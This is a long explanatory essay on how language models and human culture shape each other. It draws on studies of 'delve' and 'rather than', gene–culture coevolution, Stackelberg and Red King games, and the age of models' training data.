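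The first 18 months or so after ChatGPT's release were an unusually good time to measure these changes. Until GPT-4o reached free users in May 2024, most people who talked to a chatbot talked to GPT-3.5, which had very noticeable habits. Yakura and colleagues call this a "rare window of measurement". It was close to an ideal experiment, in which the input changes once and then stays the same. Several companies now compete and keep replacing their models, so another such window is unlikely soon.

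### Picking up a word in one sitting

Podcasts cannot show how an individual speaker picked up a word, so Yakura and colleagues ran an experiment in which 496 people played a guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot described one of six pictures, and the player had to find it. The researchers told the chatbot to always use one term from each of nine pairs, such as "vacuum flask" or "thermos bottle", and randomly assigned players to hear one version or the other.

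When players described the pictures aloud during the game, they used the chatbot's word 61% of the time and the other word 17% of the time. They then spent three minutes on arithmetic and pattern puzzles. Afterwards, with the chatbot gone, they described new pictures for an imagined human partner, and still used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other word 23% of the time. About four-fifths of the effect remained. When asked whether they had noticed anything about the chatbot's language, only 15 people mentioned its choice of words.

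So one conversation is enough to start the process, and people needn't notice it. We can learn much less from the experiment about how long the effect lasts, since everything happened in one session. The word pairs were also easy ones, because "mug" and "cup" are both ordinary words and nobody risks sounding pretentious by choosing either. "Delve", by contrast, carries some social meaning, which seems to have changed quickly.

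### Why did "delve" fall again?

The excess use of "delve" in podcasts peaked around mid-2024 and then shrank. In *Human-LLM Coevolution*, Geng and Trotta (2025) counted words in all 1.29 million abstracts posted on arXiv from 2018 to 2024 and found a slightly earlier decline. "Delve", "intricate", "pivotal", "realm" and "showcasing" had been growing more common but began to fall in April 2024, while "significant" kept rising.

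Geng and Trotta think people began to avoid ChatGPT's favourite words after researchers published lists of them in March and April. Authors could remove these words from an abstract on the day they submitted it. Leiter, Belouadi and colleagues (2024) had noticed the decline of "delve" in their survey of AI papers, and tentatively suggested that newer models prefer other words. Geng and Trotta take "newer models" to mean GPT-4o, and object that the decline began before its release. Yakura and colleagues consider both explanations possible.

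The order of events helps.

| Date | Event | Effect of polishing on the odds of "delve" |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | ChatGPT released, with GPT-3.5 | × 380 |
| March–April 2024 | Researchers publish lists of ChatGPT's favourite words | |
| 9 April 2024 | New version of GPT-4-turbo | × 100 |
| April 2024 | Marked words begin to fall in abstracts | |
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o released | × 40 |
| Mid-2024 | "Delve" peaks in podcasts | |
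| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 released | × 0.7 |
| November 2025 – April 2026 | "Delve" below its estimated baseline in podcasts | |

The dates fit the new-model explanation poorly but don't rule it out. GPT-4o came too late to start the fall, but the April version of GPT-4-turbo already used "delve" much less than GPT-3.5. For that version to have started the fall, many authors would have had to switch to it, write and submit within the same month, while free users were still getting GPT-3.5. From the summer onwards, the new models could have caused much of the fall, since an author who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o would have got far fewer "delves" without trying.

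The continued rise of "significant" rules out a third possibility, that authors had stopped using chatbots. It is less useful for telling whether authors were avoiding words such as "intricate" or newer models were using them less. Geng and Trotta reasonably say that a common word arouses no suspicion. They add that their own paper, which flagged "significant", had 11 citations, while the two that flagged those other words had 87 and 58. But "significant" would also have kept rising if newer models still used it often.

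The other marked words are a better test. According to Yakura and colleagues, OpenAI's models kept overusing largely the same words until GPT-5, and "delve" was unusual in fading earlier. Geng and Trotta likewise found that GPT-4o-mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, still added "realm", "pivotal", "intricate" and "showcasing" when it revised old abstracts. The models were still producing these words while they were becoming less common in published abstracts, so somebody was taking them out. Some authors may have had the model do it. When Geng and Trotta told GPT-4o-mini not to use the four words, it used them less but didn't drop them entirely.

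I think writers' avoidance started the fall in abstracts, and newer models then added to it for "delve". In speech, the timing fits either explanation, because use of the word peaked just as GPT-4o reached free users and "delve" was becoming a joke. If the later drop below the baseline is real, it suggests avoidance, because speakers who had merely stopped hearing "delve" from a chatbot would return to their usual rate. GPT-5 does underuse the word, but there is no sign that speakers follow models in what they avoid. However, the lowest figures come from sports and from the sample across all categories, where "delve" had hardly risen. Perhaps people who had never picked up the word learned to avoid it, or perhaps the comparison series was out of date by then.

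Avoidance matters for τ because it is a second response with its own speed. People first absorb a habit without noticing, then notice it and react. (Whether this can turn into repeated swings is a separate problem.) The reaction depends on publicity. "Delve" was rare enough to stand out, and once it had a reputation, people could drop it with almost no effort.

### "Rather than", and the trouble with published text

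The recent rise of "rather than" in research papers shows how hard it has become to measure human adoption in writing. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) tracked the phrase in papers on natural language processing (NLP), the field of computer science that deals with human language. Its frequency rose about sevenfold, from 0.134 uses per 1,000 words in 4,744 papers from 2019 to 0.993 in 1,821 papers from January to September 2026. The share of papers using it at least once rose from 36% to 94%. "Instead of", which has a similar meaning, became less common.

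The researchers gave models only the titles and abstracts of 200 of the 2019 papers and asked for full papers, to see what the models would write without further guidance.

| Who wrote the text | "Rather than" per 1,000 words |
|---|---|
| The original authors, 2019 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o, first draft | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, first draft | 1.62 |
| GPT-6-sol, first draft | 1.98 |

GPT-4o, released in May 2024, used the phrase no more than people did. OpenAI's 2026 models use it about fifteen to eighteen times as often as the original authors. Claude models also use it more than people do, at somewhat lower rates, and the oldest one in the study dates from 2025. If models caused the phrase's rise in published papers, most of that rise probably happened within about two years.

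Machine drafting could explain the increase in "rather than" even if researchers' own writing hasn't changed. If people still used the phrase at the 2019 rate in 2026, and models used it at GPT-5.6-sol's rate when working from 2026 abstracts (1.80), models would have to have written 52% of the text to account for the whole increase. At Claude Sonnet 5.5's rate of 1.06, they would have to have written 93%. People could instead have written every word themselves and picked up the phrase from models. All of these cases would produce the 2026 rate of 0.993, and as Zamaraeva and colleagues say, nobody can know how much of a given 2026 paper a model wrote.

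Editing also makes a model's influence harder to measure. The researchers used Claude to draft parts of their paper, then removed ten instances of "rather than" that it had introduced. Counting the phrase in the finished text would therefore reflect both Claude's habit of using it and the researchers' dislike of it. Anderson and colleagues chose unscripted speech for this reason.

Whether a person pastes in a model's text or picks up its phrasing as a habit matters a great deal for τ. Pasted text changes as soon as the person switches models, and can change back just as fast. A habit would take longer to form and might outlast the model. For some purposes the distinction doesn't matter, because the same phrase reaches readers and the next model's training data either way.

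Readers may already be coming to see "rather than" as a sign of machine writing, as they did with "delve". Two of the researchers labelled examples without knowing their source, and found almost none of the 2019 uses annoying but about one in ten of the 2026 uses. Two other readers took passages with the phrase for machine writing more often than passages without it, though neither could tell papers written by GPT models from those of 2019. Zamaraeva and colleagues expect this marker to be short-lived, but "rather than" is a much more ordinary phrase than "delve" and harder to give up.

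### Do the effects last, and do they go beyond words?

A strategy may be harder to copy than a word, because the next person who sees it may not understand it or may think it's wrong. Levin Brinkmann and colleagues tested this in 2022, in *Hybrid social learning in human–algorithm cultural transmission*. They arranged players of a planning game in chains, where each could learn from the one before, and put an algorithm with different biases from people's into some of the chains. Players who came right after the algorithm scored higher, but the gain soon disappeared further down the chain because people drifted back to the solutions they would have preferred anyway.

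By contrast, the machines' strategy lasted in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, where players could choose their teachers and write down what they had learned. A better idea from a machine can die out within a few learners or last, depending on whether people can see that it works and explain it. Professional Go players could do both when they studied AlphaGo, since they could replay its moves and see who won. These experiments measure time in generations of learners, not months, so they can't give a value for τ, but they show that a fast response may not last.

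Changes in opinion are even harder to measure. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave a random 55 of them access to a chatbot. Heavy use of the chatbot was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took no side. Part of that increase may reflect who the heavy users were, because people with access chose how much to use it. The increase is also in essays written with the chatbot, and someone who writes a neutral essay may still hold the same opinion as before.

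The same paper is a better guide to what happens when no human choice is involved. The researchers had three companies' models edit 86 student essays from 2021, before ChatGPT. The models made large revisions in much the same direction, even when asked only to fix the grammar, whereas the students' own revisions had been small and had gone in many directions. This sort of change requires no learning and starts with the first request.

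A model can also change an institution's norms. About 21% of the peer reviews for ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, were machine-written or heavily machine-edited. Those reviews scored papers one point higher on average and put less weight on clarity and importance. If reviewers switched models, the standards could shift again at the next conference, even if no reviewer had changed their mind about what makes a good paper.

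The best evidence of a lasting change in belief comes from deliberate persuasion. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had GPT-4 argue with people against a conspiracy theory they believed. Belief fell by about 20% on average and was still down two months later. So a short conversation can change an opinion for longer than at least one of today's intervals between model releases. But the researchers had instructed the model to persuade, on topics where the evidence is lopsided. Finding out whether ordinary use shifts opinions in the same way, and over how many months, would require a study of attitudes similar to the podcast study, with regular surveys before and after a release and a measure of what the model tends to say.

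### How long is τ?

The podcast figures allow a rough estimate for speech. In science and technology, "delve" was 44% above its control on average over months 13 to 18, so call it 44% after 15.5 months. To get τ we also need the level at which it would have settled, and it turned round before anyone could find out. Putting different levels into the formula gives

| If "delve" would have settled at | Share covered after 15.5 months | τ |
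|---|---|---|
| +50% | 88% | 7 months |
| +60% | 73% | 12 months |
| +100% | 44% | 27 months |

These numbers are uncertain, because the interval around the 44% is wide and the real curve may have had a different shape. When Yakura and colleagues tried different starting dates for the change, the words ChatGPT uses unusually often showed the greatest acceleration with a start in September 2023, more than nine months after the release. That would fit an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly while the habit is still rare.

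The estimate also includes the time people took to start using ChatGPT. It reached 100 million users within two months, but many people began much later. Some podcasters probably picked up "delve" from colleagues who had got it from the chatbot. In a simulation by Yakura and colleagues, a single fixed source also influenced speakers with no link to it, through their neighbours. Today more than a billion people use language models every week, so a model's new habit would reach most of its audience at once. I therefore guess that τ for speech is now nearer the bottom of the range, although nobody has measured it.

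Other parts of culture respond at other speeds.

| What changes | Rough response time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Text that people take straight from a model | Days to weeks after they switch models | Each model's habits show up in its first drafts |
| A speaker's choice between two ordinary words | Minutes, but nobody knows how long it lasts | Experiment with 496 people |
| Avoidance of a notorious word in writing | Weeks to begin, probably months to run its course | Abstracts from April 2024 |
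| Habitual word choice in unscripted speech | About 7 to 27 months | "Delve" in science and technology podcasts |
| Retreat from a notorious word in speech | Roughly 6 to 19 months | Podcasts from mid-2024 to early 2026 |
| Opinions and norms that people hold as their own | Unknown | No comparable monthly record |

The range for the decline of "delve" in speech depends on the same kind of guess. The middle of the last period measured came about 19 months after the peak. If the word's use had fully settled by then, τ was about six months or less, and if it had fallen only 63% of the way to its settled level, τ was about 19 months.

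There is therefore no single τ to compare with the release interval. Drafted text can keep up with models that change every month or two, but spoken habits can't, because they change over 7 to 27 months, or about three to twelve of OpenAI's recent intervals between flagship releases. A spoken habit can still form if successive models share it. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o all overused "delve", so the models' habit lasted well over two years even though the weights changed several times.

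## Which side leads, the fast one or the slow one?

A bus company changes its timetable twice a year. When a factory opens, workers crowd onto the early buses, and the company adds another one at the next change. Here the passengers led, because they changed first. But the company also leads, although it changes less often. Its timetable stays the same long enough for passengers to plan around it, so they use it to decide when to leave home.

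One side can lead by precedence, which means changing before the other side does. It can also lead by commitment, which means holding still long enough that the other side adapts to it, and this lets it influence where both end up. People who disagree about whether genes or culture lead often mean different things by "lead", and people discussing AI models can easily do the same.

### Do genes hold culture on a leash?

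In the early 1980s Charles Lumsden and Edward O. Wilson argued that genes control culture in the long run. Wilson's phrase, quoted in *The Role of Canalization and Plasticity in the Evolution of Musical Creativity*, was "the genes hold culture on a leash". *Long-term gene–culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition* (Waring and Wood, 2021) summarises Lumsden and Wilson's conclusion that culture depends on the genetic traits that let people learn from one another and can't undermine those traits for ever. If a custom leaves its followers with fewer children, people who are genetically less inclined to adopt it will have more descendants, and over many generations the custom will become harder to spread.

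The best evidence that genes hold culture on a leash comes from early stone tools. The oldest known tools are 3.3 million years old, and toolmakers then hardly changed their designs for nearly 2 million years. Archaeologists suspect that the toolmakers' inherited abilities were holding their culture back. Colour words offer weaker evidence. Languages tend to acquire them in a similar order, starting with black and white and then red, probably because of how human vision works. But genes don't seem to limit how many colour words a language has.

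Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2010) argue in *Gene–Culture Coevolution in the Age of Genomics* that culture has played an "active, leading role" in the evolution of genes. Culture usually changes faster than genes, so it keeps putting people into new conditions, where natural selection favours different genes. The people who moved from Africa into colder parts of Eurasia presumably survived at first with clothing, shelter and fire, and only later evolved stockier bodies and lighter skin. Populations with a long history of starchy diets carry more copies of a gene for digesting starch.

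These two positions conflict less than they seem to. A dog on a leash usually walks in front of its owner, so it leads by precedence, but the owner leads by commitment because the leash limits how far the dog can go. Culture could likewise come first in nearly every episode of human evolution and still be limited to what human brains can learn.

Waring and Wood dispute the leash metaphor more directly, because they argue that culture usually determines the outcome as well. If genes hold culture on a leash, they write, "culture is dragging them straight off the trail". They argue that the advantages of storing more cultural knowledge probably drove the growth of the human brain, so culture loosened the limits that had held it back. Culture can also solve a problem before genetic evolution does, which they call cultural pre-emption. For example, surgeons can deliver a baby that is too large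 for its mother's pelvis, so natural selection against such births has weakened slightly.

The evidence that culture came first is good for the last 10,000 years but weak for earlier periods. Richerson and colleagues point out that the large modern human brain appeared perhaps 150,000 years before the elaborate tools and art of the Upper Palaeolithic, which looks more like genes going first. They suggest that small populations may have kept culture simple in the meantime, but admit that their hypothesis may not always, or ever, be correct. Waring and Wood's stronger claim has a similar problem, because recent cases of culture driving genes are much easier to document than ancient cases of genes limiting culture. Counting known cases would therefore favour culture even if the two had been equally common.

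### Milk came before the gene

Lactase persistence, the ability to digest milk sugar as an adult, is the best-dated case. In Europe it depends mostly on a single genetic variant.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 5400–4800 BC | Farmers on the Vistula, in what is now Poland, processed milk with strainers |
| Early Neolithic, the time of the first farmers | The variant was very rare or absent in central Europe |
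| By about 4000 BC | Herders in eastern Africa drank milk, while the genetic adaptation was absent or rare there |
| 3000 BC – AD 1200 | The variant became more common in Europe |
| Middle Ages | The variant was common in central Europe |

The Polish strainers appear in *4000 years of human dietary evolution in central Germany*. The African evidence comes from *Ancient proteins provide evidence of dairy consumption in eastern Africa*, which reports milk proteins preserved in hardened plaque on ancient teeth. Itan, Powell and colleagues (2009), in *The Origins of Lactase Persistence in Europe*, cite ancient DNA as evidence that the variant was rare early on. Krüttli, Bouwman and colleagues (2014), in *Ancient DNA Analysis Reveals High Frequency of European Lactase Persistence Allele*, found that it was common in medieval remains. *Discoveries and advances in plant and animal genomics* combines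 that result with the earlier DNA to date the variant's rise.

So the variant became common somewhere between 1,800 and 6,600 years after Europeans began using milk, or about 70 to 260 generations of 25 years each. The range is wide because nobody has dated the rise more closely, but dairying came first even at the low end. That order makes sense because the variant would have brought little advantage to people without fresh milk.

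People used milk for a long time without being able to digest it properly as adults, probably partly by making cheese, which contains less milk sugar and also keeps and travels well. If so, farmers first adapted their food to human digestion, which stayed the same for thousands of years. Genes led by commitment during that period, although dairying led by precedence overall.

Culture changes faster than genes, so dairying came first, but it could change genes only because people kept it up for a very long time. *The Role of Canalization and Plasticity in the Evolution of Musical Creativity* makes the general point that a cultural environment becomes a source of selection when it stays stable over many generations. A fashion for milk that came and went within a century would have left almost no genetic trace.

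Kasser and colleagues discuss an analysis of ancient and modern European DNA covering roughly the last 5,000 years, in which migration and chance explained virtually all the changes in gene frequencies. Even the strong selection for lactase persistence affected only a tiny part of the genome, so this case shouldn't be generalised to the whole genome. Culture may have influenced the rest by helping people migrate, for instance with wagons and horse riding, but that is a different way of leading genetic change from dairying's effect on one gene.

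### How update speed decides who leads

Unlike genes, developers and users can plan, and game theory has a model for this, the Stackelberg game, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. One player, the leader, moves first, knowing that the other, the follower, will then choose the best reply. The Stackelberg equilibrium is the leader's best move together with the follower's best reply to it.

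Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, apply this to people who adapt their behaviour to a computer program that makes decisions about them. For example, loan applicants open extra credit cards to raise the credit scores that a bank uses to decide on loans. Earlier research had assumed that the developer always leads by releasing a program, and that people respond at once. Zrnic and colleagues instead let both sides learn over time, at different speeds.

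They illustrate the result with a spam filter. Suppose first that the filter stays the same for many months. Spammers then have time to try different emails and find the ones that get through best before the developer updates the filter. A sensible developer would therefore judge each possible filter by how well it works after spammers have adapted, which is how a Stackelberg leader chooses.

Now suppose the developer retrains the filter every couple of hours, while spammers change their emails once a week. An email that beats the current filter helps them little, because the retrained filter will block it for most of the week. The spammers are now the leaders, and they do better by choosing emails that still get clicks after the developer, now the follower, has retrained the filter.

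So the slower side leads in the sense of commitment, provided it takes the other side's reaction into account. Some drivers for ride-sharing apps have led in this way by agreeing to log off at the same time, waiting for the pricing program to raise fares in response to the shortage, and then logging back on.

Leading can be a disadvantage. In rock-paper-scissors, the player who shows a hand first loses. More generally, when one player's gain is the other's loss, following is never worse than leading. Zrnic and colleagues also found cases where both sides prefer people to lead.

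A program predicts an outcome by multiplying one measured feature by a weight *w*. The feature has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and for honest data the right weight is 1. People want high predictions, and each of them can inflate the feature by up to 2 without changing the real outcome. If everyone inflates it by *m*, the weight that fits the data best is

*w* = 1/(1 + *m*²)

and inflating the feature raises each person's prediction by *mw*, or *m*/(1 + *m*²).

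If the developer updates slowly, people face a fixed weight, so they inflate by the full 2. The developer expects this and sets the weight to 0.2. If the developer updates quickly, people can see that inflating more will lower the weight the program gives the feature. Their gain is greatest when *m* is 1, so they stop there.

| | Developer leads | People lead |
|---|---|---|
| How far people inflate the feature | 2 | 1 |
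| Weight in the program | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| People's gain in predicted outcome | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Program's error (half the mean squared error, without noise) | 0.40 | 0.25 |

In this example, both sides do better when people lead, because people who expect a reaction have a reason to restrain themselves. If people could inflate the feature by no more than 1, the order would make no difference. The example also requires that the program can't subtract a constant, because doing so would cancel any inflation that everyone shares. Zrnic and colleagues proved that in logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no predictions, both sides do at least as well when people lead, and in some of their simulations both did better. They didn't test other kinds of program, so the result may not hold for chatbots.

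The general result about speed also needs several assumptions. One side must usually be much faster than the other, so that it can settle between the slower side's updates. A moderate gap can be enough if the faster side improves steadily and continues each time from where it left off. People must learn well enough to do about as well, on average, as the best fixed choice would have done. A developer who leads must be able to find the best program by making small changes and seeing what happens once people have reacted. The proof that this works requires the developer's losses to be convex, which roughly means that they form a single bowl with no separate dips to get stuck in.

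Zrnic and colleagues also assume that people's speed is fixed and that only the developer can choose its speed. If both sides could choose and both wanted to lead, each might try to be slower than the other, and in the extreme case neither would ever move.

### The Red King effect

Slowness can also help when nobody plans anything. Biologists usually expect fast evolution to be an advantage, since a predator that can't keep up with its prey will go hungry. Their name for this is the Red Queen effect. It comes from a Lewis Carroll story in which the Red Queen has to run constantly to avoid falling behind. But Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003) found in *The Red King Effect* that in a mutualism, a relationship that benefits both species, the slower-evolving species is likely to get a disproportionate share of the benefits.

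In their basic game, an individual is either generous and contributes to the partnership, or selfish and leaves the work to its partner. The table uses the payoffs from *The Red Queen and King in finite populations* (Veller, Hayward and colleagues, 2017), with the row player's payoff first.

| | Partner is generous | Partner is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| **Generous** | *k*, *k* | 1, 2 |
| **Selfish** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

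If both are selfish, neither gets anything. Each would rather be selfish with a generous partner and get 2, but doing all the work for 1 is still better than refusing and getting 0. When *k* is below 2, the two populations end up in one of two stable states, in which one species is entirely generous and the other entirely selfish. The question is which species ends up selfish and gets the higher payoff.

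*Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games* (Gokhale and Traulsen, 2013) works through the case *k* = 1.5. Here, being generous and being selfish work equally well when two-thirds of the other species are generous. Being selfish is better above that share and worse below it.

Suppose fewer than two-thirds of each species are generous at the start. Individuals in both species would do better by being generous, so generosity spreads in both, but faster in the fast one. Soon more than two-thirds of the fast species are generous. From then on, individuals in the slow species do better by being selfish, and the slow species eventually gets the 2. The fast species ends up generous because it responded sooner to the immediate gain.

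If more than two-thirds of each species are generous at the start, the fast species wins instead, because it becomes selfish sooner. If all starting mixtures are equally likely, though, both species begin above two-thirds only 11% of the time, and both begin below it 44% of the time. In the remaining 44%, one species begins above and the other below, and speed makes no difference. A species that evolves extremely slowly therefore gets its preferred outcome from 67% of starting points, compared with 50% when the speeds are equal.

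O'Connor (2017), in *The cultural Red King effect*, explains the advantage with an example from the economist Thomas Schelling. Two drivers speed towards each other, and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other has to swerve, being the only one who still can. The slow species is like the driver without a wheel, although it did not choose to be in that position.

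### When the fast side wins after all

The advantage depends on the payoffs. For any *k* in this game, an extremely slow species wins from 1/(3 − *k*) of the starting points.

| *k*, the payoff to each when both are generous | Share of starting points from which the slow side wins | Who benefits from the difference in speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | Fast side |
| 0.5 | 40% | Fast side |
| 1 | 50% | Neither |
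| 1.5 | 67% | Slow side |

This is a serious limit because Veller and colleagues consider the game a true mutualism only when *k* is below 1, and in that range the fast side has the advantage.

The number of partners also matters. When Gokhale and Traulsen had each individual play with 19 partners from the other species, and one generous player could produce the benefit for everyone, the tipping point fell from 67% to about 6%. From almost any starting mixture, individuals then do better if they stop contributing, so the side that changes faster wins.

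Gao, Li and Wang (2015), in *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects*, found that the advantage also depends on rewards and on how many partners each side has. In their game with many players, the fast species had the advantage at first, but it passed to the slow species when generous players received a large enough extra reward. Equal rewards on both sides never moved the advantage from the slow species to the fast one, but unequal rewards could move it either way. The host gained when one slow host dealt with many fast partners, while the fast side gained when many hosts dealt with many partners, as plants and soil fungi do.

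The advantage can also disappear over time. In the original game, the populations settle permanently in one state. Veller and colleagues added rare mutations, which occasionally shift a pair of species from one state to the other. Over a very long time, the starting point stops mattering, and in their model neither longer nor shorter generations gave an advantage in a mutualism. Several other short-run results reversed over that longer period.

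O'Connor's work shows a similar effect between minority and majority groups. Members of a small minority meet members of the majority much more often than the reverse. The minority therefore learns faster how to deal with the other group, and in many simulations it ends up accepting the smaller share. When two groups could each demand 4, 5 or 6 parts out of 10, the slower one was more likely to end up with 6. When the lowest possible demand was below 3, the faster group had the advantage instead. A longer institutional memory can have the same effect as slow learning. This may also apply to language models, because a large corpus of mostly old text works like a long memory.

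A similar game may take place between chatbot developers and users. Suppose a model misunderstands vague requests. Users can learn to write careful instructions, or the developer can train the model to cope with vague ones. Each would rather leave the work to the other, but both lose if nobody does it. Users can adapt in an afternoon, while a new version of the model takes weeks or months, so users will probably adapt first. The developer then sees fewer failures and has less reason to fix the problem.

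We can't infer from the biological results how often this happens. One model serving millions of people looks like Gao and colleagues' single host, a situation that would favour the developer. But people can choose among several companies' models, which is closer to many hosts with many partners. Unlike a host species, a developer can also notice what is happening and act before users leave.

### What fixed weights give a developer

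Because a model's weights normally stay fixed between releases, people can treat the model as fixed and adapt to it. This lets the developer lead by committing to a model before people respond to it. Whether the developer uses that lead to steer culture depends on how it chooses the next weights.

Suppose people would use some phrase 10 times per million words if there were no language models. With a model that uses the phrase *M* times per million words, they settle halfway between 10 and *M*. A developer who wants the phrase to become rarer can train the model never to use it, and people will settle at 5. A developer who simply trains each new model to match people's current use is not steering at all. If releases continue long enough, both people and model end up at 10, the level people would have had anyway. (Repeated retraining doesn't always settle so neatly.)

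A developer can also steer by accident. Suppose post-training makes every new model use the phrase 20 more times per million words than the people it learned from. People then end up using it 30 times per million words, and the model 50. Nobody chose those numbers, but they result from the developer's post-training. "Delve" was probably a real example. A company steers deliberately when it writes a norm into its model's constitution.

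The outcome for the spam filter depended on how quickly each side responded to the other. The number of releases can be a misleading measure of that speed. New weights trained on the same old text don't respond to new slang at all, so the model is slow on that trait however often new versions are released. On a trait that raters can penalise, such as flattery, the same model may change well before people's general ideas about politeness do.

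Which side leads can therefore depend on the trait. People learn tricks for writing prompts within days, so they adapt to the model. Slow-moving parts of culture, such as laws, school curricula and journals' style rules, may stay the same through dozens of releases, and developers have to adapt to them. Like dairying, these parts of culture can influence the slower system because people maintain them.

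Most users, however, aren't trying to influence the next model when they pick up a word from a chatbot. This matters more for the half of Zrnic and colleagues' result in which people lead than for the half in which the developer leads. A developer can lead people who respond by habit, as long as their response is predictable. But to benefit from leading, people have to anticipate how the model will change and usually have to act together, as the ride-sharing drivers did. Companies that write web pages to get chatbots to recommend their products may do this. Ordinary speakers almost certainly don't, although their language can still change first and the next model can still copy it.

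### Who changed first?

Precedence is easier to establish, but it must be established one trait at a time, because the same release may copy one word from people and introduce another to them. For each trait, researchers need to know when it first appeared in human speech or writing and when it first appeared in a model's weights.

| Observation | If the model came first | If culture came first |
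|---|---|---|
| Human record before the release | The trait is rare or stable | The trait is already spreading |
| Earlier weights | The trait is common in a model before people take it up | The trait is missing from models whose data end before it spread |
| Timing of the later change | Unscripted speech changes after the release, first among heavy users | The trait appears in models with a later cutoff, or after complaints that developers acted on |
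| Comparison between model families | People pick up the habits of the family they use | Several families acquire the trait once their data include it |

The rise of "delve" fits the middle column, but its fall in abstracts probably fits the last column better. The side that leads can therefore change over the course of a single word's rise and fall.

The four models that Anthropic released in the first half of 2026 with a January cutoff would make a good test for the last column. Researchers could pick a word that people began writing in February. If Opus 5, which has data up to May, used it without prompting and none of the four did, then culture came first. Researchers would have to turn off web search and, because one word could appear by chance, test several.

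The side that changes first may not have caused the other to change, since a news event can give people and models the same new word. Comparison words and groups of people who use models to different degrees can help check for this. The data also have to be dated more finely than the gap between releases. If a trait is rising in monthly human records while models change every month or two, yearly counts can't show which came first.

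To find evidence of commitment, researchers would have to compare similar groups whose models changed at different rates and see whether they ended up with different habits. They could compare businesses that kept one version of GPT-4o for two years with otherwise similar businesses that moved to each new model. If staff at the first kind had picked up more of their model's habits, that would suggest that staying unchanged had given the model more influence, even if every one of those habits had started with people.

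## Does the lag leave models and culture mismatched?

A model that stays the same can influence culture, but it also goes out of date. Mismatch is the gap between the culture that developers fitted a model to and the culture in which people use it. Mismatch can also arise when a developer replaces a model that people have built habits around.

### Adaptive lag and the reply to it

In biology, evolutionary mismatch occurs when a trait that suited a species' past environment serves it badly in its present one. The usual example is our taste for salt, fat and sugar. These were probably scarce for our ancestors, so a strong appetite for them helped. Now that they are easy to get, the same appetite can lead people to eat so much of them that they become ill.

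Laland and Brown (2006), in *Niche Construction, Human Behavior, and the Adaptive-Lag Hypothesis*, point out that every species has some adaptive lag, because natural selection takes time to respond to a change. The adaptive-lag hypothesis is the stronger claim that this lag is unusually large in modern humans. Some leading evolutionary psychologists defend it, arguing that our ancestors spent most of the last two million years hunting and gathering in small groups, and that technology has since changed our surroundings too fast for our genes to keep up.

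Laland and Brown reject the hypothesis because people also change their surroundings to suit themselves, which biologists call niche construction. Clothes and fires keep our bodies at temperatures they can stand. When such changes cause new problems, culture often solves them before genes do. Typhoid spread in crowded towns, for instance, and people eventually built sewers. Where culture has no remedy, selection can be faster than biologists used to think. Selection of the typical strength found in a review of 63 studies would shift a trait by one standard deviation in 25 generations, or about 500 years in humans.

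Laland and Brown's main evidence is that the human population grew rapidly after the invention of farming, which would be odd if modern surroundings suited us badly. This is a good argument about survival and reproduction but a weaker one about health, since a population can grow while many of its members have diabetes. Laland and Brown accept salt, fat and sugar as an exception.

All three responses have counterparts in AI. People can adapt their surroundings to a model, for example by writing web pages it can read easily. Developers can make up for old weights with fast layers such as web search, or train new weights. But while a beaver builds its own dam, a model's surroundings are changed for it by people, sometimes without their meaning to.

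In 1922, the American sociologist William Ogburn described a similar delay within culture, which he called "cultural lag". He argued that technology usually changes first, and laws and customs catch up later. Machines injured American factory workers for decades before states passed laws to compensate them. Ogburn would probably have counted AI as a technology that changes first, but the picture of culture stored in a model's weights lags behind the culture itself.

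### How old is a deployed model's data?

On release day, the newest text in a model's training data is *L* old. By the time the developer replaces the model, it is *L* + *T* old. The age rises steadily in between, so the average is halfway:

mean age = *L* + *T*/2

| Data lag *L* (months) | Release interval *T* (months) | Age at release | Age at replacement | Mean age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6 | 9 | 15 | 12 |
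| 9 | 1 | 9 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 |

Compared with the first row, releasing six times as often lowers the mean age by only 2.5 months, while cutting the data lag from nine months to one lowers it by eight months. The last row is close to recent flagship models, provided each release has newer data.

If culture drifts at a steady speed, the mismatch is that speed multiplied by the age of the model's training data. Suppose the share of writers who use a new spelling rises by 2 percentage points a month. A model with 12-month-old data will be 24 points behind, and one with 4-month-old data will be 8 points behind. If the trend reverses, however, an old model can happen to match current usage again.

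The formula uses the age of the newest text, but a model that reproduces the average of its corpus is as out of date as that average. If the relevant text averages five years old at release, switching from six-monthly to monthly releases lowers its mean age by 4%, from 63 months to 60.5.

Researchers can also measure a model's effective cutoff, the date its knowledge actually reaches. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) describes one way to do this, which is to test how well a model predicts text from different months and take the month it predicts best. In the same study, small open-weight models were asked about 18 facts that change regularly, and their answers did not point to any one year. *LLMLagBench* (2025) put the effective cutoff of OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B at September 2023, ten months before what it lists as OpenAI's stated cutoff. A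 model's knowledge can also extend a few months past its stated cutoff, according to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025).

### Text, words and facts newer than the data

Researchers call the resulting loss of performance temporal misalignment. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) measured it in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* by training a separate small model on each year of web text in three large collections, the longest covering 2013 to 2025. They tested each model on text from every year and compared it with the model trained on the test year. Models did worse the further their training year was from the test year. The loss was also larger when the test text was newer than the training text, as it is for every deployed model.

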